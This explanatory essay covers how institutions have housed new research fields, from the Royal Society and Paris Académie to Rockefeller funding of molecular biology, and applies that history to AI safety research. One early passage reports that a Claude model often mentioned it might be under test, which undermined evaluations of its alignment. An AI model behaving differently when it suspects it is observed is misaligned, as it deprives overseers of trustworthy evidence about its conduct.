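# Institutional homes for AI safety research: academies, research centres and state-backed bodies

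## What does a new research field need from an institution?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Alignment researchers try to make these systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Others test systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, or look for ways to keep them under human oversight. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to adopt AI. Its researchers now work in universities, charities, AI companies and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

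A line of research rarely outlives its founders on enthusiasm alone. It needs an institutional home, meaning a lasting organisation that gives it readers, standing and money. The experimenters who founded the Royal Society in London in 1660 needed one too. But an organisation that keeps a field alive also gains some say over what the field studies, which has been a difficulty ever since.

### Why AI safety research fits badly into existing departments

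Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether that harm comes from a biased hiring tool or a pandemic. They also document how often people in the field use the term only for catastrophic risks from future systems. A definition based on serious harm falls between these two uses, covering present-day cyberattacks and a future loss of control but not every question about fairness in software. The choice matters because a discipline's boundary affects what its members read, whom they work with and which of them politicians treat as experts.

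However the field is defined, it contains an unusual mix of work. Some researchers examine the inside of neural networks to trace how an input leads to an output. Some attack models as a malicious user would, to see what they can extract. Others write philosophical arguments about why capable machines might seek resources, or draft licensing schemes. A computer science department can judge the experiments but would struggle to referee the philosophy, and the reverse is true of a philosophy department.

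Timing adds to the difficulty, because some of the most serious risks concern systems more capable than any that exist, and researchers often have to study a stand-in. For example, one way to test methods today for supervising a machine that knows more than its supervisor is "sandwiching", which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. Researchers choose a subject in which the model knows more than a lay person but less than an expert, have the lay person supervise the model, and ask the expert how well the supervision worked. They hope that methods that work in this setting will also work where no expert exists, but a referee could reasonably doubt that.

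The evaluation group Apollo Research has already judged its tests of one Claude model unreliable as evidence of alignment, because the model's output so often mentioned that it might be under test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats such behaviour as a practical obstacle to safety testing. If officials act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may come first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma.

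AI safety researchers also need access to the most capable models, which belong to frontier developers, the companies that build them. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Universities cannot easily build their own, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars by Bengio and colleagues' estimate. Bengio and colleagues add that companies keep internal systems more capable than those they sell, so outside researchers may be studying models that the developers have already surpassed.

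### Audience, legitimacy and funding

A field needs an audience that regularly reads, judges and uses its work. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that scientists working in complete isolation would carry on for a while with the problems they already had, but would then run out, because new problems come from other people's results. Journals and meetings let researchers share those results.

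AI safety researchers found many of their readers outside the journals. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. So the community set up its own training, funding and publishing, which made it faster but meant its work got less scrutiny. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close networks that relied heavily on trust and reputation, with a risk that everyone would come to think alike.

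Legitimacy is acceptance by other scientists, officials or the public that a line of research is real and worth support. Prizes, professorships and invitations to advise governments confer it. *New academic fields as social movements*, a study of how strategic management became a university subject, traces legitimacy partly to intellectual persuasion and partly to following the norms and standards of neighbouring fields. Researchers who bypass journals give up an easy way to gain respectability. They can still gain it by contributing to official advice, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and whose advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

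Funding pays for posts, equipment and training. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, studied how young fields grew and listed what often works in academic ones: workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and calls for proposals. Nearly everything on the list provides readers or standing along with labour. A fellowship, for example, trains a future reader of the field's work, and a professorship confers standing as well as a salary.

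### How "scientist" became a job

In *The Scientist's Role in Society* (1971), the sociologist Joseph Ben-David asked why earlier societies produced brilliant students of nature but no steady growth of knowledge. He answered that these people were physicians, philosophers or engineers who studied nature on the side, and when one of them died nobody had the duty to continue the work. Growth became continuous once society recognised the scientist as a separate role with its own purpose and standards of success. Ben-David placed the turning point in the seventeenth century, above all in England, where inquiry into nature won respect as a pursuit in its own right. Regular research careers came only in the nineteenth century, chiefly through German universities.

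AI safety research has developed in nearly the reverse order, with companies and institutes paying people to do it full time before there was wide agreement on what counts as doing it well. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) counts it as the newest of several research communities around AI that have not consolidated as disciplines, with output that circulates largely as preprints from industry laboratories.

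Ben-David also thought that society's influence was limited, and by Greenfeld's account he considered science almost impermeable to wider social forces. That position drew considerable opposition within sociology. Even if one rejects it, it is useful to distinguish influence over which questions researchers study, called agenda control, from influence over their answers. Outside support may determine whether anyone studies a question without changing the answer. Agenda control is harder to detect than interference with results because critics can't find errors in a study that nobody ran.

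### Why some intellectual movements succeed

Ben-David explains how science as a whole found a place. For a single new field the better guide is "A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements" (2005), by the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross. They define such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme (a connected set of questions and methods) against resistance from other scholars. If nobody resists, nobody needs a movement. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) sets out their four propositions, which in plain terms run as follows:

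1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the dominant ideas of the day. They can afford the risk of dissent.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, including funding, jobs, prestige, and rare equipment or data.
3. It does better the more places it has where members can meet potential recruits over a sustained period, such as laboratories, departments, conferences and retreats.
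4. Its success depends on framing, that is, on presenting its ideas in ways that speak to the concerns of people already in the field.

AI safety research has high-status backers, including Stuart Russell, who sat on the Singapore steering committee, and Bengio. Its framing has been less settled. *Building and Governing AI Systems* describes the names for this kind of concern moving in waves, from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety. The field looks vulnerable on the second proposition, because its rare equipment is the models themselves.

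*Understanding Society*, written by a philosopher, criticises the theory for offering generalisations about favourable conditions and saying little about the mechanisms in particular cases. Frickel conceded in an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), that case studies cannot by themselves produce general knowledge, and he wanted explicitly comparative work. The proposition about resources is also close to a truism. Frickel's more interesting underlying claim is that scientists are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. He thinks ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances. Muehlhauser interviewed him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, so more than a decade ago at least some people in the field were studying how movements succeed.

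### Four levers of control

Whoever funds research can influence which questions get studied without altering any results. Corporate AI research tends to concentrate on matters that arise before a product's release, such as alignment and testing, and pays less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This may be innocent, since people who build models will naturally study how to build them, but an outsider sees the same pattern whether or not it was intended.

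Funding is the most familiar way to influence research. A funder decides which proposals go ahead and which grants to renew. It seldom has to forbid anything, because applicants who know its preferences write proposals to suit them. Appointments work more slowly but their influence lasts longer, because a director or professor makes years of small decisions that no funder will review. Control over publication comes after the research, through a referee's rejection, a long delay or a sponsor's right to cut passages.

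Finally, a new field needs access to what it studies, as astronomers need telescope time and historians need archives. AI safety researchers need model access, meaning permission to test or study a company's AI model beyond what ordinary customers can do. Even ordinary use has conditions. Organisations have begun to try AI in job interviews and police interviews, yet the terms of some models bar academics from testing them for those purposes, according to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), which proposes a standard clause permitting genuine research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "safe harbors" that would protect responsible testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts, and notes that companies could promise this by contract before any legislature acts. The proposal is evidence that critics fear retaliation, but it does not establish how often companies retaliate.

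Different parties can control these levers. A charity may pay a researcher's salary, a university may appoint her and a journal may publish whatever she finds, but she will still depend on a company for access to the model. When one party controls several levers, there is a risk of capture, in which a body comes to serve those it depends on instead of its stated purpose.

### Who should choose the questions?

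Polanyi wanted scientists to govern research themselves. He compared research to a giant jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work alone, few of the pieces will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group achieves little more than that person could alone. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another and each watches for the opening that the latest piece has created. Nobody has to understand the whole, because each scientist can judge the work next to her own, and these overlapping areas of competence add up to what Polanyi called scientific opinion. He thought scientific opinion should govern appointments, journals and grants, and as long as it did, he did not mind whether the money was public or private.

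He argued against steering science because its advances are unpredictable. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," he wrote, "you cannot shape it." On a BBC programme in January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked for technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded within months.

Polanyi also had a test case. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised on state money for British universities, asked the Royal Society to list subjects deserving preference. A year later the Society sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research, but almost nothing happened. One recommendation concerned chemistry, yet nobody mentioned it to Polanyi, a chemistry professor at Manchester. He took the episode as proof that a central authority cannot improve on the spontaneous growth of science, but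 it mostly shows that advice changes little when universities are free to ignore it. The Singapore Consensus may have as little effect, because no funder has to follow the research priorities that its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to settle.

Polanyi's opponents began from the public interest. In January 1943 a large London meeting of the Association of Scientific Workers, attended by many distinguished scientists, resolved that research should cease to be an end in itself. Three years later, as the state took over much of the cost of expanding the universities, their vice-chancellors declared that government had "not only the right, but the duty" to check that universities covered every field the national interest required. The democratic argument for this view is that scientists know which problems are promising but have no special authority over which harms matter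 most to everybody else. Polanyi's own tests of merit were plausibility, scientific value and originality, and did not include public benefit.

The objection applies strongly to AI safety research, which exists to serve a purpose outside science. Polanyi thought that guiding research towards any such purpose deflected it, though he allowed for emergencies and excluded industrial and government laboratories, where much AI safety research happens. The public also cannot simply leave the choice of research to companies. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so developers may have too little reason to pay for research that would prevent them.

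In *Does Citizenship Matter in the Republic of Science?*, Antonowicz, Cantwell and colleagues (2025) see the rift between defenders of academic freedom and advocates of managerial control widening in the decades after Polanyi wrote. How far his warning applies to AI safety research depends largely on how predictable the work is. Nobody can commission the idea that would make a highly capable system reliably safe, so the warning holds there. But officials can ask in advance whether a particular model would help a novice make a pathogen, and pay someone to investigate. Even then, the public is entitled only to set priorities. A government may fairly decide to spend more on preventing AI-assisted cyberattacks, but it has no right to choose researchers for their loyalty or withhold their findings.

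## How did the first scientific academies make experimental science respectable?

In the mid-seventeenth century, universities still taught the study of nature largely from ancient authors, and experimenters had no established way to convince strangers of their results. Academies founded in London and Paris in the 1660s helped solve this problem. The Royal Society chose its own members and was funded mainly by their subscriptions, so on paper it was close to Polanyi's ideal of scientists governing themselves. The French crown gave the Académie des sciences pensions and premises, and the Académie worked for the crown in return.

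### Witnesses in London

The Royal Society began meeting in November 1660 and obtained royal charters in 1662 and 1663. The charters made it a legal corporation that could elect its own officers and license books for publication, but they brought no income.

In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), a study of the chemist Robert Boyle, Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer explained how members of the Royal Society turned an experiment into an accepted fact. Boyle put a mercury barometer inside a glass vessel, pumped out the air and watched the mercury fall. He did this in front of witnesses whose word others would trust, including the mathematicians John Wallis and Christopher Wren, and named them in print. He described the trial, including its failures, in enough detail that a distant reader could feel present, which Shapin and Schaffer call "virtual witnessing". He also kept the observation separate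 from its explanation, so people who disagreed about whether a vacuum could exist could still agree that the mercury fell.

The Royal Society made experiments a routine part of its meetings. From 1662 it employed Robert Hooke as Curator of Experiments to perform them, and it recorded the results in register books. Moxham explains in *Fit for print* that registration credited a discovery to its author and, if members had watched the experiment, also gave the claim their collective authority.

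Most members of the early Royal Society did no research; they paid dues, voted and watched. According to Hunter (1976), in *The Social Basis and Changing Fortunes of an Early Scientific Institution*, fewer than twenty members gave the Society most of its impetus, out of 131 in 1663 and 228 by 1669. Thomas Sprat, who wrote the Society's official *History* in 1667, defended having so many such members by arguing that science needed "plain, diligent, and laborious observers" as well as learned ones.

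Some members mattered mainly for their rank. The Society admitted Privy Councillors and the higher nobility without scrutiny, and by 1668 its membership lists included royalty, ministers and bishops. Its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, sent the printed lists to his correspondents, who wrote back impressed. These members made experimental science more respectable, though they knew little about it. The Society was nominally open to all classes, but teachers of mathematics and makers of scientific instruments almost never became Fellows, even though they worked with it and had considerable expertise.

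### A journal the Society did not own

Oldenburg started the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665 as a private business and hoped to live on the income. The Society's council licensed each issue, but he carried the financial risk and chose the contents. Nearly half of what he printed up to his death in 1677 had never been presented to the Society. Full accounts of experiments appeared beside book summaries, requests for information and single-paragraph news items. Fellows read it to learn about work abroad, and foreigners read it for news from London.

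The Society repeatedly denied that the *Transactions* was its own journal, though by Moxham's account nearly everyone except the editors treated it as the Society's. The Society wanted a grander publication for research it had paid for, and in January 1678 its council ordered a yearly volume of finished investigations in the Society's name. Hooke, who was supposed to supply much of the material, had too many other duties and distrusted the Society's handling of his discoveries, and the scheme faded away. The *Transactions* survived because later secretaries could afford to lose money on it. Hans Sloane reckoned that twenty years as editor had cost him more than £1,500. The Society did not formally take charge of the journal until 1752.

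The early Royal Society's journal, its most imitated innovation, survived because a few individuals put their own money and effort into it. The Society contributed its name and its correspondence, and consistently wanted someone to keep publishing.

### What subscriptions could not buy

Each Fellow owed a shilling a week, or £2 12s a year. Charles II made the Society two grants, but neither helped much. The first, a share of the proceeds of the Irish land settlement, yielded nothing. The second was Chelsea College, which brought nearly twenty years of legal trouble before the Society sold it back to the crown in 1682.

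The Fellows often failed to pay their subscriptions. They left unpaid £625 of the £866 due in 1666 and £1,818 of the £1,957 due in 1672. A full year's subscriptions from some 220 Fellows would have come to less than £600, so the 1672 total must have included several years of debt. The Society responded by asking Fellows to sign a legally binding promise to pay, and in 1682 and 1685 it removed more than sixty names from its list.

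Hunter blames lack of money for much of the decline in experiments. Between 1663 and 1687 the Society often spent a third of its budget on experimental staff and equipment, yet it could not keep the staff. In 1686 it also paid for a lavish history of fishes that hardly anyone bought, so Edmond Halley, the Society's clerk, put his own money into publishing Newton's *Principia*. The last paid curator left in 1687, and the Society employed no experimental demonstrator for most of the next twenty years.

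The Society was independent of the crown, but it still had to please its audience. Its officers wanted well-attended meetings, both to satisfy the rules on elections and to keep the Society from becoming a clique, and Hunter found that the officers gave too much time to unproductive experiments on popular subjects. When Hooke, whom the Society employed, held back his results, it insisted on approving written descriptions of his experiments before he performed them. The amateur era lasted until the nineteenth century. According to AIM25, a catalogue of London archives, the Society decided in 1847 to elect Fellows solely for their scientific work, and three years later the government gave it £1,000 to support research.

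### Pensions and ministers in Paris

Louis XIV founded the Académie in 1666 on the advice of his finance minister, Jean-Baptiste Colbert. It was much smaller than the Royal Society, with 62 members in its first 33 years, and it met privately in the King's Library. At first, members were supposed to do research and publish it collectively. According to McClellan's *L'Académie royale des sciences (1666-1793)* (2007), that plan failed mainly because they wanted to choose their own subjects and receive credit for their own work.

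The Académie's fortunes depended on the minister in charge of it. Colbert was generous, especially towards subjects with practical uses. The marquis de Louvois, who took over in 1683, was less interested, and *A Company of Scientists* (Stroup, 1990) describes a decline that the members lamented. Louvois stopped paying the pension of the elderly chemist Samuel Duclos. He also had the house of Claude Perrault, who had designed the Académie's programme of plant research, pulled down to make room for a library. Meetings that lasted four or five hours in good times could barely fill two. In 1691 the next minister, Louis de Pontchartrain, revived the study of plants by appointing a new chemist and a new botanist. All three ministers used appointments and pay to control what the Académie studied.

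New rules in 1699 strengthened the Académie's position. They are preserved in the Académie des sciences' collection of past and present rules, *Statuts et règlement intérieur actuels et anciens*. The king still gave the Académie orders through a secretary of state. Members nominated three candidates for each salaried place and the king chose one, by custom their first choice. Candidates for the senior grades needed a substantial publication, a celebrated course of lectures, an invention or a discovery. Members had to repeat their experiments before colleagues where possible, and the Académie was to redo important experiments done elsewhere and record whether the results agreed.

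The Académie's salaried members received 3,000, 1,800 or 1,200 livres a year according to seniority, substantial sums but not enough on their own for a comfortable middle-class life. In return they judged other people's work. When an outsider presented a paper or a machine, the director usually named two or three members to examine it and report on whether it deserved approval or publication. The full meeting almost always agreed with their report. McClellan counts 3,990 such commissions between 1699 and 1793, and an established member might sit on a dozen or more in a year. Inventors who wanted a royal patent had to go through this procedure, so even people with no interest in science had reason to care about the Académie's judgement.

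The crown funded the Académie and chose its patrons, but the members judged the science and could also publish it without going through the royal censors. By 1790 the Académie's annual volumes had carried about 3,400 papers. Each author first read the paper aloud to the members, and a committee decided whether to print it. McClellan sees this as the first time the people who produced knowledge controlled its publication, and he traces back to it both peer review and the practice of settling priority by publication date.

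State money also paid for research on a scale that subscriptions of a shilling a week could not. In the 1730s the Académie sent expeditions to Lapland and Peru to measure the Earth's curvature, and the results favoured Newton's account over the one held by Descartes's followers. But the Académie was small and largely chose its own new members, which made it prone to nepotism. Two families related by marriage, the Cassinis and the Maraldis, supplied six academicians and wrote 13% of the papers in its volumes.

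### One prize question, from announcement to effect

The Académie reached people outside its employment by setting questions and paying for the best answer. Its first contest, begun in 1720 with private money, offered between 2,000 and 2,500 livres every two years for work on astronomy or navigation. By McClellan's count, the Académie held at least 143 contests and awarded more than 200,000 livres. Some of the questions were practical, such as how to light a city or improve a clock.

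The 1774 contest was about the Moon. Halley had compared ancient and modern records of eclipses and suspected that the Moon was slowly speeding up, which nobody could derive from Newton's theory of gravity. Leonhard Euler, the leading mathematician of the day, had concluded in an essay for an earlier Paris contest that gravity could not be the cause. A committee of the Académie chose the question, which was announced in printed notices, and newspapers spread the news across Europe. Competitors sent in essays under a motto instead of a name. A committee read them, and the Académie declared the winner at its public meeting in the spring.

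Joseph-Louis Lagrange, then working in Berlin, won. He calculated whether the slightly irregular shapes of the Earth and Moon could account for the acceleration, found that they could not, and suggested that the ancient observations might be wrong. The Académie published his essay, and other mathematicians kept working on the problem. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace traced the acceleration to a slow change in the shape of the Earth's orbit. His explanation seemed sufficient until the 1850s, when John Couch Adams showed that it covered only about half of the effect. Astronomers now attribute the rest to the tides, which slow the Earth's rotation.

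The Académie had paid for a negative result and a mistaken suspicion, but the money was well spent. By setting the question, it showed Europe's best mathematicians that a small discrepancy deserved their time, and Lagrange ruled out one explanation for those who followed. Laplace might have taken up the problem anyway, so nobody can say how much the prize sped up the answer.

The Berlin academy, which employed Lagrange, was founded in 1700 and had a third kind of funding, a state monopoly on the sale of calendars. It ran contests in philosophy as well as science. In 1763 it gave first prize to Moses Mendelssohn, ahead of Immanuel Kant, for an essay on whether metaphysics could be as certain as geometry. For the 1780 contest, the academy's patron, Frederick II of Prussia, ordered it to ask whether deceiving the people could be useful. The academy complied but did not settle on a single answer,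 dividing the prize between an essay that answered yes and one that answered no.

### Who was kept out

Thomas Hobbes thought Boyle's experiments proved much less than the Royal Society believed. He argued that the air pump leaked, so it could not show whether a vacuum existed. He also held that experiments could never reveal causes with the certainty of geometry, and he complained that the Society's supposedly public trials were open only to people it chose to admit. The Society never elected him, although he was one of the most famous philosophers in England and knew several of its members.

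Shapin and Schaffer treat the quarrel as one about social order. After a civil war, the experimenters offered a way for people to disagree politely about causes while accepting the same facts. Hobbes rejected this because he thought knowledge that rested on the consent of a private group was neither certain nor safe. Hunter's evidence makes a simple political ban unlikely. The Society took in radicals and royalists, Puritans and Catholics, and Hunter concludes that it excluded nobody on doctrinaire political or religious grounds.

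Hobbes's exclusion was still mostly gatekeeping. He had claimed to square the circle, and Wallis had refuted his proofs in print. That was a fair reason to distrust his mathematics, but not to keep him away from the air-pump experiments. The pump did leak, and Boyle improved it and answered Hobbes in print. It might have been useful to have a critic present at the experiments.

The Académie handled the case of Franz Anton Mesmer better. Mesmer was a physician who claimed to cure illness by directing an invisible fluid, "animal magnetism", through the body. In 1784 the French government appointed a commission of academicians and doctors that included Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. Mesmer would not cooperate, so they tested his follower Charles Deslon. Deslon magnetised one tree in Franklin's garden, and the commissioners led a blindfolded boy to several others. He fainted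 at a tree that Deslon had not touched. In further trials, people reacted strongly when they wrongly believed they were being treated and felt nothing when they were treated without knowing it. The commissioners concluded that the fluid did not exist and that imagination, imitation and touch produced the effects.

The tests served as quality control, since Deslon took part and would have passed if the fluid had worked as he said. The commission can be criticised for declining to judge the treatment by its cures. It reasoned that patients often recover unaided, which is true, but it could have accounted for this by comparing treated and untreated patients. The tests also showed that belief alone could send people into convulsions, a discovery that deserved more research than it got.

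The Académie treated most of the people it turned away less carefully. It sensibly refused to consider claims to have squared the circle or built a perpetual-motion machine, but McClellan says that its rejections were neither timid nor courteous and that they alienated a growing part of the public. It rebuffed Jean-Paul Marat, who had hoped for recognition as a physicist and later became a leading journalist of the Revolution. By then critics were calling the Académie despotic.

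Defenders of the Paris Academy of Sciences argued that it was useful, but on 8 August 1793 the revolutionary Convention abolished all the royal academies as too close to the monarchy. Two years later a new constitution created a National Institute, whose first section took over the sciences. The state still wanted scientific advice, but the old academy had depended too completely on the monarchy to survive it. The Royal Society had never received much from the crown, so it had less to lose from a change of regime.

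### Did academies raise growth and invention?

Talented people might have done the same work without an academy, so famous members and thick volumes do not show that it made a difference. Economic historians have tried to measure the effect. In *Seeds of Knowledge*, Curtis and de la Croix found that a 10% increase in scholars' output between 1000 and 1800 went with 1.4% higher income per person in the scholars' home regions in 1900. But they counted universities and academies together, and prosperous regions may have produced more scholars.

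Zanardello (2025) provides a more direct test in *Early Modern Academies, Universities and Growth*. She used population growth in about 2,000 European cities, measured every fifty years from 1500 to 1900, as a stand-in for economic growth, for which no city figures exist. She compared the change in growth in the 82 cities that gained an academy with the change over the same years in cities that never had one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of fixed advantages such as a good harbour.

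Zanardello found that cities with a new academy at first grew about 9% more slowly than the others, but a century later they were growing about 10% faster. The gain came from academies in which most members worked on science or medicine. Their cities grew about 14% faster after a century and 16.5% faster after 150 years, whereas cities with literary academies grew more slowly at first and saw no later gain. Universities also improved by about 40% in cities with a scientific academy. Zanardello measured their quality by how prominently their best professors appear in today's library catalogues and on Wikipedia, which favours people later generations chose to remember.

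Zanardello does not claim to have proved cause and effect. Her case is stronger because the two groups of cities had been growing at similar rates beforehand, and because most of the academies were founded by local scholars, not by kings investing in booming towns. Yet a town with enough scholars to start an academy may have been about to prosper for other reasons. The estimates for universities, and for scientific academies after a century, also fall just short of statistical significance. Over a hundred years, railways and factories could also have affected growth.

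The evidence on invention comes from a different sort of body, the German economic societies, which collected practical knowledge, ran libraries and offered prizes for improvements to local industry. Cinnirella, Hornung and Koschnick (2024), in *Flow of Ideas*, mapped the 3,300 members of 15 such societies founded between 1764 and 1800, divided Germany into squares about 15 kilometres across, and counted the valuable patents granted in each between 1877 and 1914. Doubling the density of members was associated with 21% more patents and 16% more exhibitors at the Vienna World's Fair of 1873.

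Places that were already enterprising may have attracted members. Cinnirella and colleagues therefore used the distance to a society's meeting place, which affected how easily people could take part but, they argue, did not otherwise affect later invention. The estimated effect rose slightly, to 25%. The argument fails if the societies met in towns that would have done well anyway, though the researchers found no sign that such places had been attracting more notable people beforehand.

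Their most telling evidence is that places with members in the same society later patented similar kinds of technology, while places with members in different societies did not. In Saxony, where the society offered prizes for better textiles, pairs of counties with members became more likely to open factories in the same branches of the textile trade, but only after the society was founded in 1764.

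## How did institutes, foundations and military money create new fields in the twentieth century?

Academies could offer prizes and pensions, but by the 1920s laboratory science cost far more than these would cover. In the United States, private foundations, above all Carnegie and Rockefeller, had become the most important patrons of academic research. Kohler (1976) explains in *The Management of Science* that government and industry spent more, but mostly on research by their own staff.

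### Rockefeller money and the new biology

The Rockefeller officers knew their position was delicate, because they answered to no voters and critics already saw the foundation as a vested interest in disguise. So in the 1920s they gave mostly to institutions, for buildings and endowment, and left the universities to decide which scientists would benefit. One Rockefeller board granted $16 million for the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, and only 1.6% of it went directly to research.

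American universities then grew until no foundation could influence all of them with capital grants. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged the competing Rockefeller boards into one foundation and steered it towards research grants. The natural sciences division still lacked a plan. Its first full-time director, a plant physiologist, wanted to fund the science behind forestry and agriculture, but he resigned in 1931. Warren Weaver, who took over in 1932, was a mathematical physicist with no training in biology. He thought the future of physical science lay in applying it to living things, and that belief led to the foundation's biology programme.

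Weaver paid for individual projects. A typical grant ran for three years at about $6,700 a year and brought physical scientists and biologists together around a new technique. He backed Harold Urey and a group at Columbia University who used heavy water in biological experiments. He also backed The Svedberg in Uppsala, who was adapting the ultracentrifuge, a machine that separates large molecules by spinning them very fast. By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics. Because each grant covered one specified piece of work, he could select the work carefully and often influence it discreetly.

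He had hoped to rely on grants to institutions instead, but the financial crisis of 1933 and 1934 ruled them out. The trustees also ended support for the earth sciences and trimmed fellowships outside the favoured fields. Kohler points out that each cut gave the officers more control over the remaining money.

Weaver looked for fields with some record of success and plenty of unused potential. He left most of nutrition to government agencies and drug companies, which already paid for it. He relied on long acquaintance when choosing people. In notes for new staff, which the research blog Nintil reproduces, he advised them to talk to fellowship candidates in their own laboratories, sitting on stools and smoking with them. An officer who hesitated about a candidate was to say no. To show why personal qualities mattered, he described a man who was almost certainly the world's best expert on oak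 genetics, but who swore violently, did not take baths and could not find a job. This approach lets a funder act quickly on good judgement, but it can also lead him to pass over people he would not enjoy meeting.

Several eminent scientists objected when Fosdick reviewed the programme in 1934. Simon Flexner, who ran the Rockefeller Institute for medical research, argued that grants tied to a plan would tempt scientists into subjects they did not care about. He also thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to dominate research in biology. Henry Dakin, a chemist with a private laboratory, asked for less planning and "more scientific opportunism". Polanyi later made a similar case. Fosdick partly agreed, writing that if a foundation announced an interest in anthropology or astronomy, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. He kept the programme anyway and told the officers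 to be tactful.

The trustees threatened Weaver's programme more than the scientists did. One trustee wanted to spend much of the foundation's money on studying crime, arguing that civilisation might collapse before basic research proved useful. Weaver presented his programme to the trustees as a new science of man that might bring human behaviour under rational control, and he asked whether genetics could one day "breed, in the future, superior men". Once the economy had recovered and the trustees trusted him, he talked less about usefulness and moved towards chemistry. In 1938 he named the work "molecular biology". Fosdick's protection allowed him to pursue one aim for long enough to make a difference, which large grants alone could not have done.

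### Did the foundation make molecular biology?

Of 18 Nobel laureates in molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, 15 had received Rockefeller money. Weaver noted that they had received it, on average, more than nineteen years before the prize. The record shows that he was good at finding able people, but some of them would have succeeded anyway, and historians have argued for decades over how much credit the foundation deserves.

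Kay (1993), in *The Molecular Vision Of Life*, attributes the rise of molecular biology to systematic efforts by leading scientists and their sponsors to steer biology towards a shared vision of science and society. Kohler makes a narrower claim, that Weaver changed what biochemists did. Few of the people Weaver funded under the heading of biochemistry were biochemists in the usual sense, and the discipline's older American leaders were conspicuously absent. But by the late 1930s there was a younger generation of biochemists, many of them from his programme, who knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge.

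In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard account, and four historians published replies. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) sets out her argument. Abir-Am accepted that Rockefeller grants had moved the tools of physics into biology, which she called colonisation, and had made biologists think in terms of molecules sooner. But she denied that this created the discipline that took shape in the 1960s. By then governments had replaced foundations as the main patrons, and the war had changed the standing of physics.

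García Deister extends the criticism to accounts of a famous discovery. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, explained how a bacterium switches on its genes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. Historians often present this as the solution to one of the fundamental problems the foundation had set out to solve. García Deister thinks this account reads the result back into the past, because it assumes that a funder defined the question in advance, when researchers kept reformulating it.

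Abir-Am's argument about the discipline is the more convincing one, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Weaver himself. In 1936 he admitted that a considerable part of his grants had increased the amount of research without changing its nature. Two years later he described biophysics as "still for the most part an orphan subject", which able young physicists avoided because it offered little chance of a permanent job. He knew that a field needed more than research grants. Building one in biophysics would have taken professorships, laboratories and systematic recruitment, which the foundation was unwilling to take on.

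Kohler's claim about practice still holds despite this. Private foundations were the main source of money for American biology until 1945, so a scientist whom the Rockefeller Foundation turned down had few other funders to approach. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* describes the foundation as helping to set the stage for the field, which seems about right. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* notes a further dispute over whether the foundation's policies concentrated power unfairly and let promising lines of research lapse. That charge is hard to assess because there is no list of the experiments that Weaver's preferences discouraged.

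By the 1950s government and industry were funding molecular biology on a larger scale, and Weaver urged the foundation to move to agriculture, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The foundation could leave without ending the field because richer funders were already supporting it.

### Permanent jobs in Cambridge, a network across Europe

One of those patrons was the Medical Research Council, which distributes British government money for medical science. In 1947 it set up a small unit in the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge's physics department, for Max Perutz and John Kendrew, who were using X-rays to work out the structure of proteins. Rockefeller money had supported Perutz before the war, and the council now gave the work a lasting base. In Frickel and Gross's terms, the head of the Cavendish, the Nobel laureate Lawrence Bragg, was a high-status scientist who lent his reputation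 to a movement that had little of its own.

The arrangement required patience. Perutz began studying haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in 1937 and did not obtain its structure until 1959. A funder who demanded results every three years might have stopped him long before then. Meanwhile Francis Crick joined the unit to work on proteins, and in 1953 he and James Watson, a visiting American, proposed the double-helix structure of DNA, although the council had not set up the Cambridge unit to study DNA. They used X-ray evidence from Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins's laboratory at King's College London. In 1962 Perutz and Kendrew shared one Nobel Prize, Crick, Watson and Wilkins shared another, and the unit became part of a new Laboratory of Molecular Biology.

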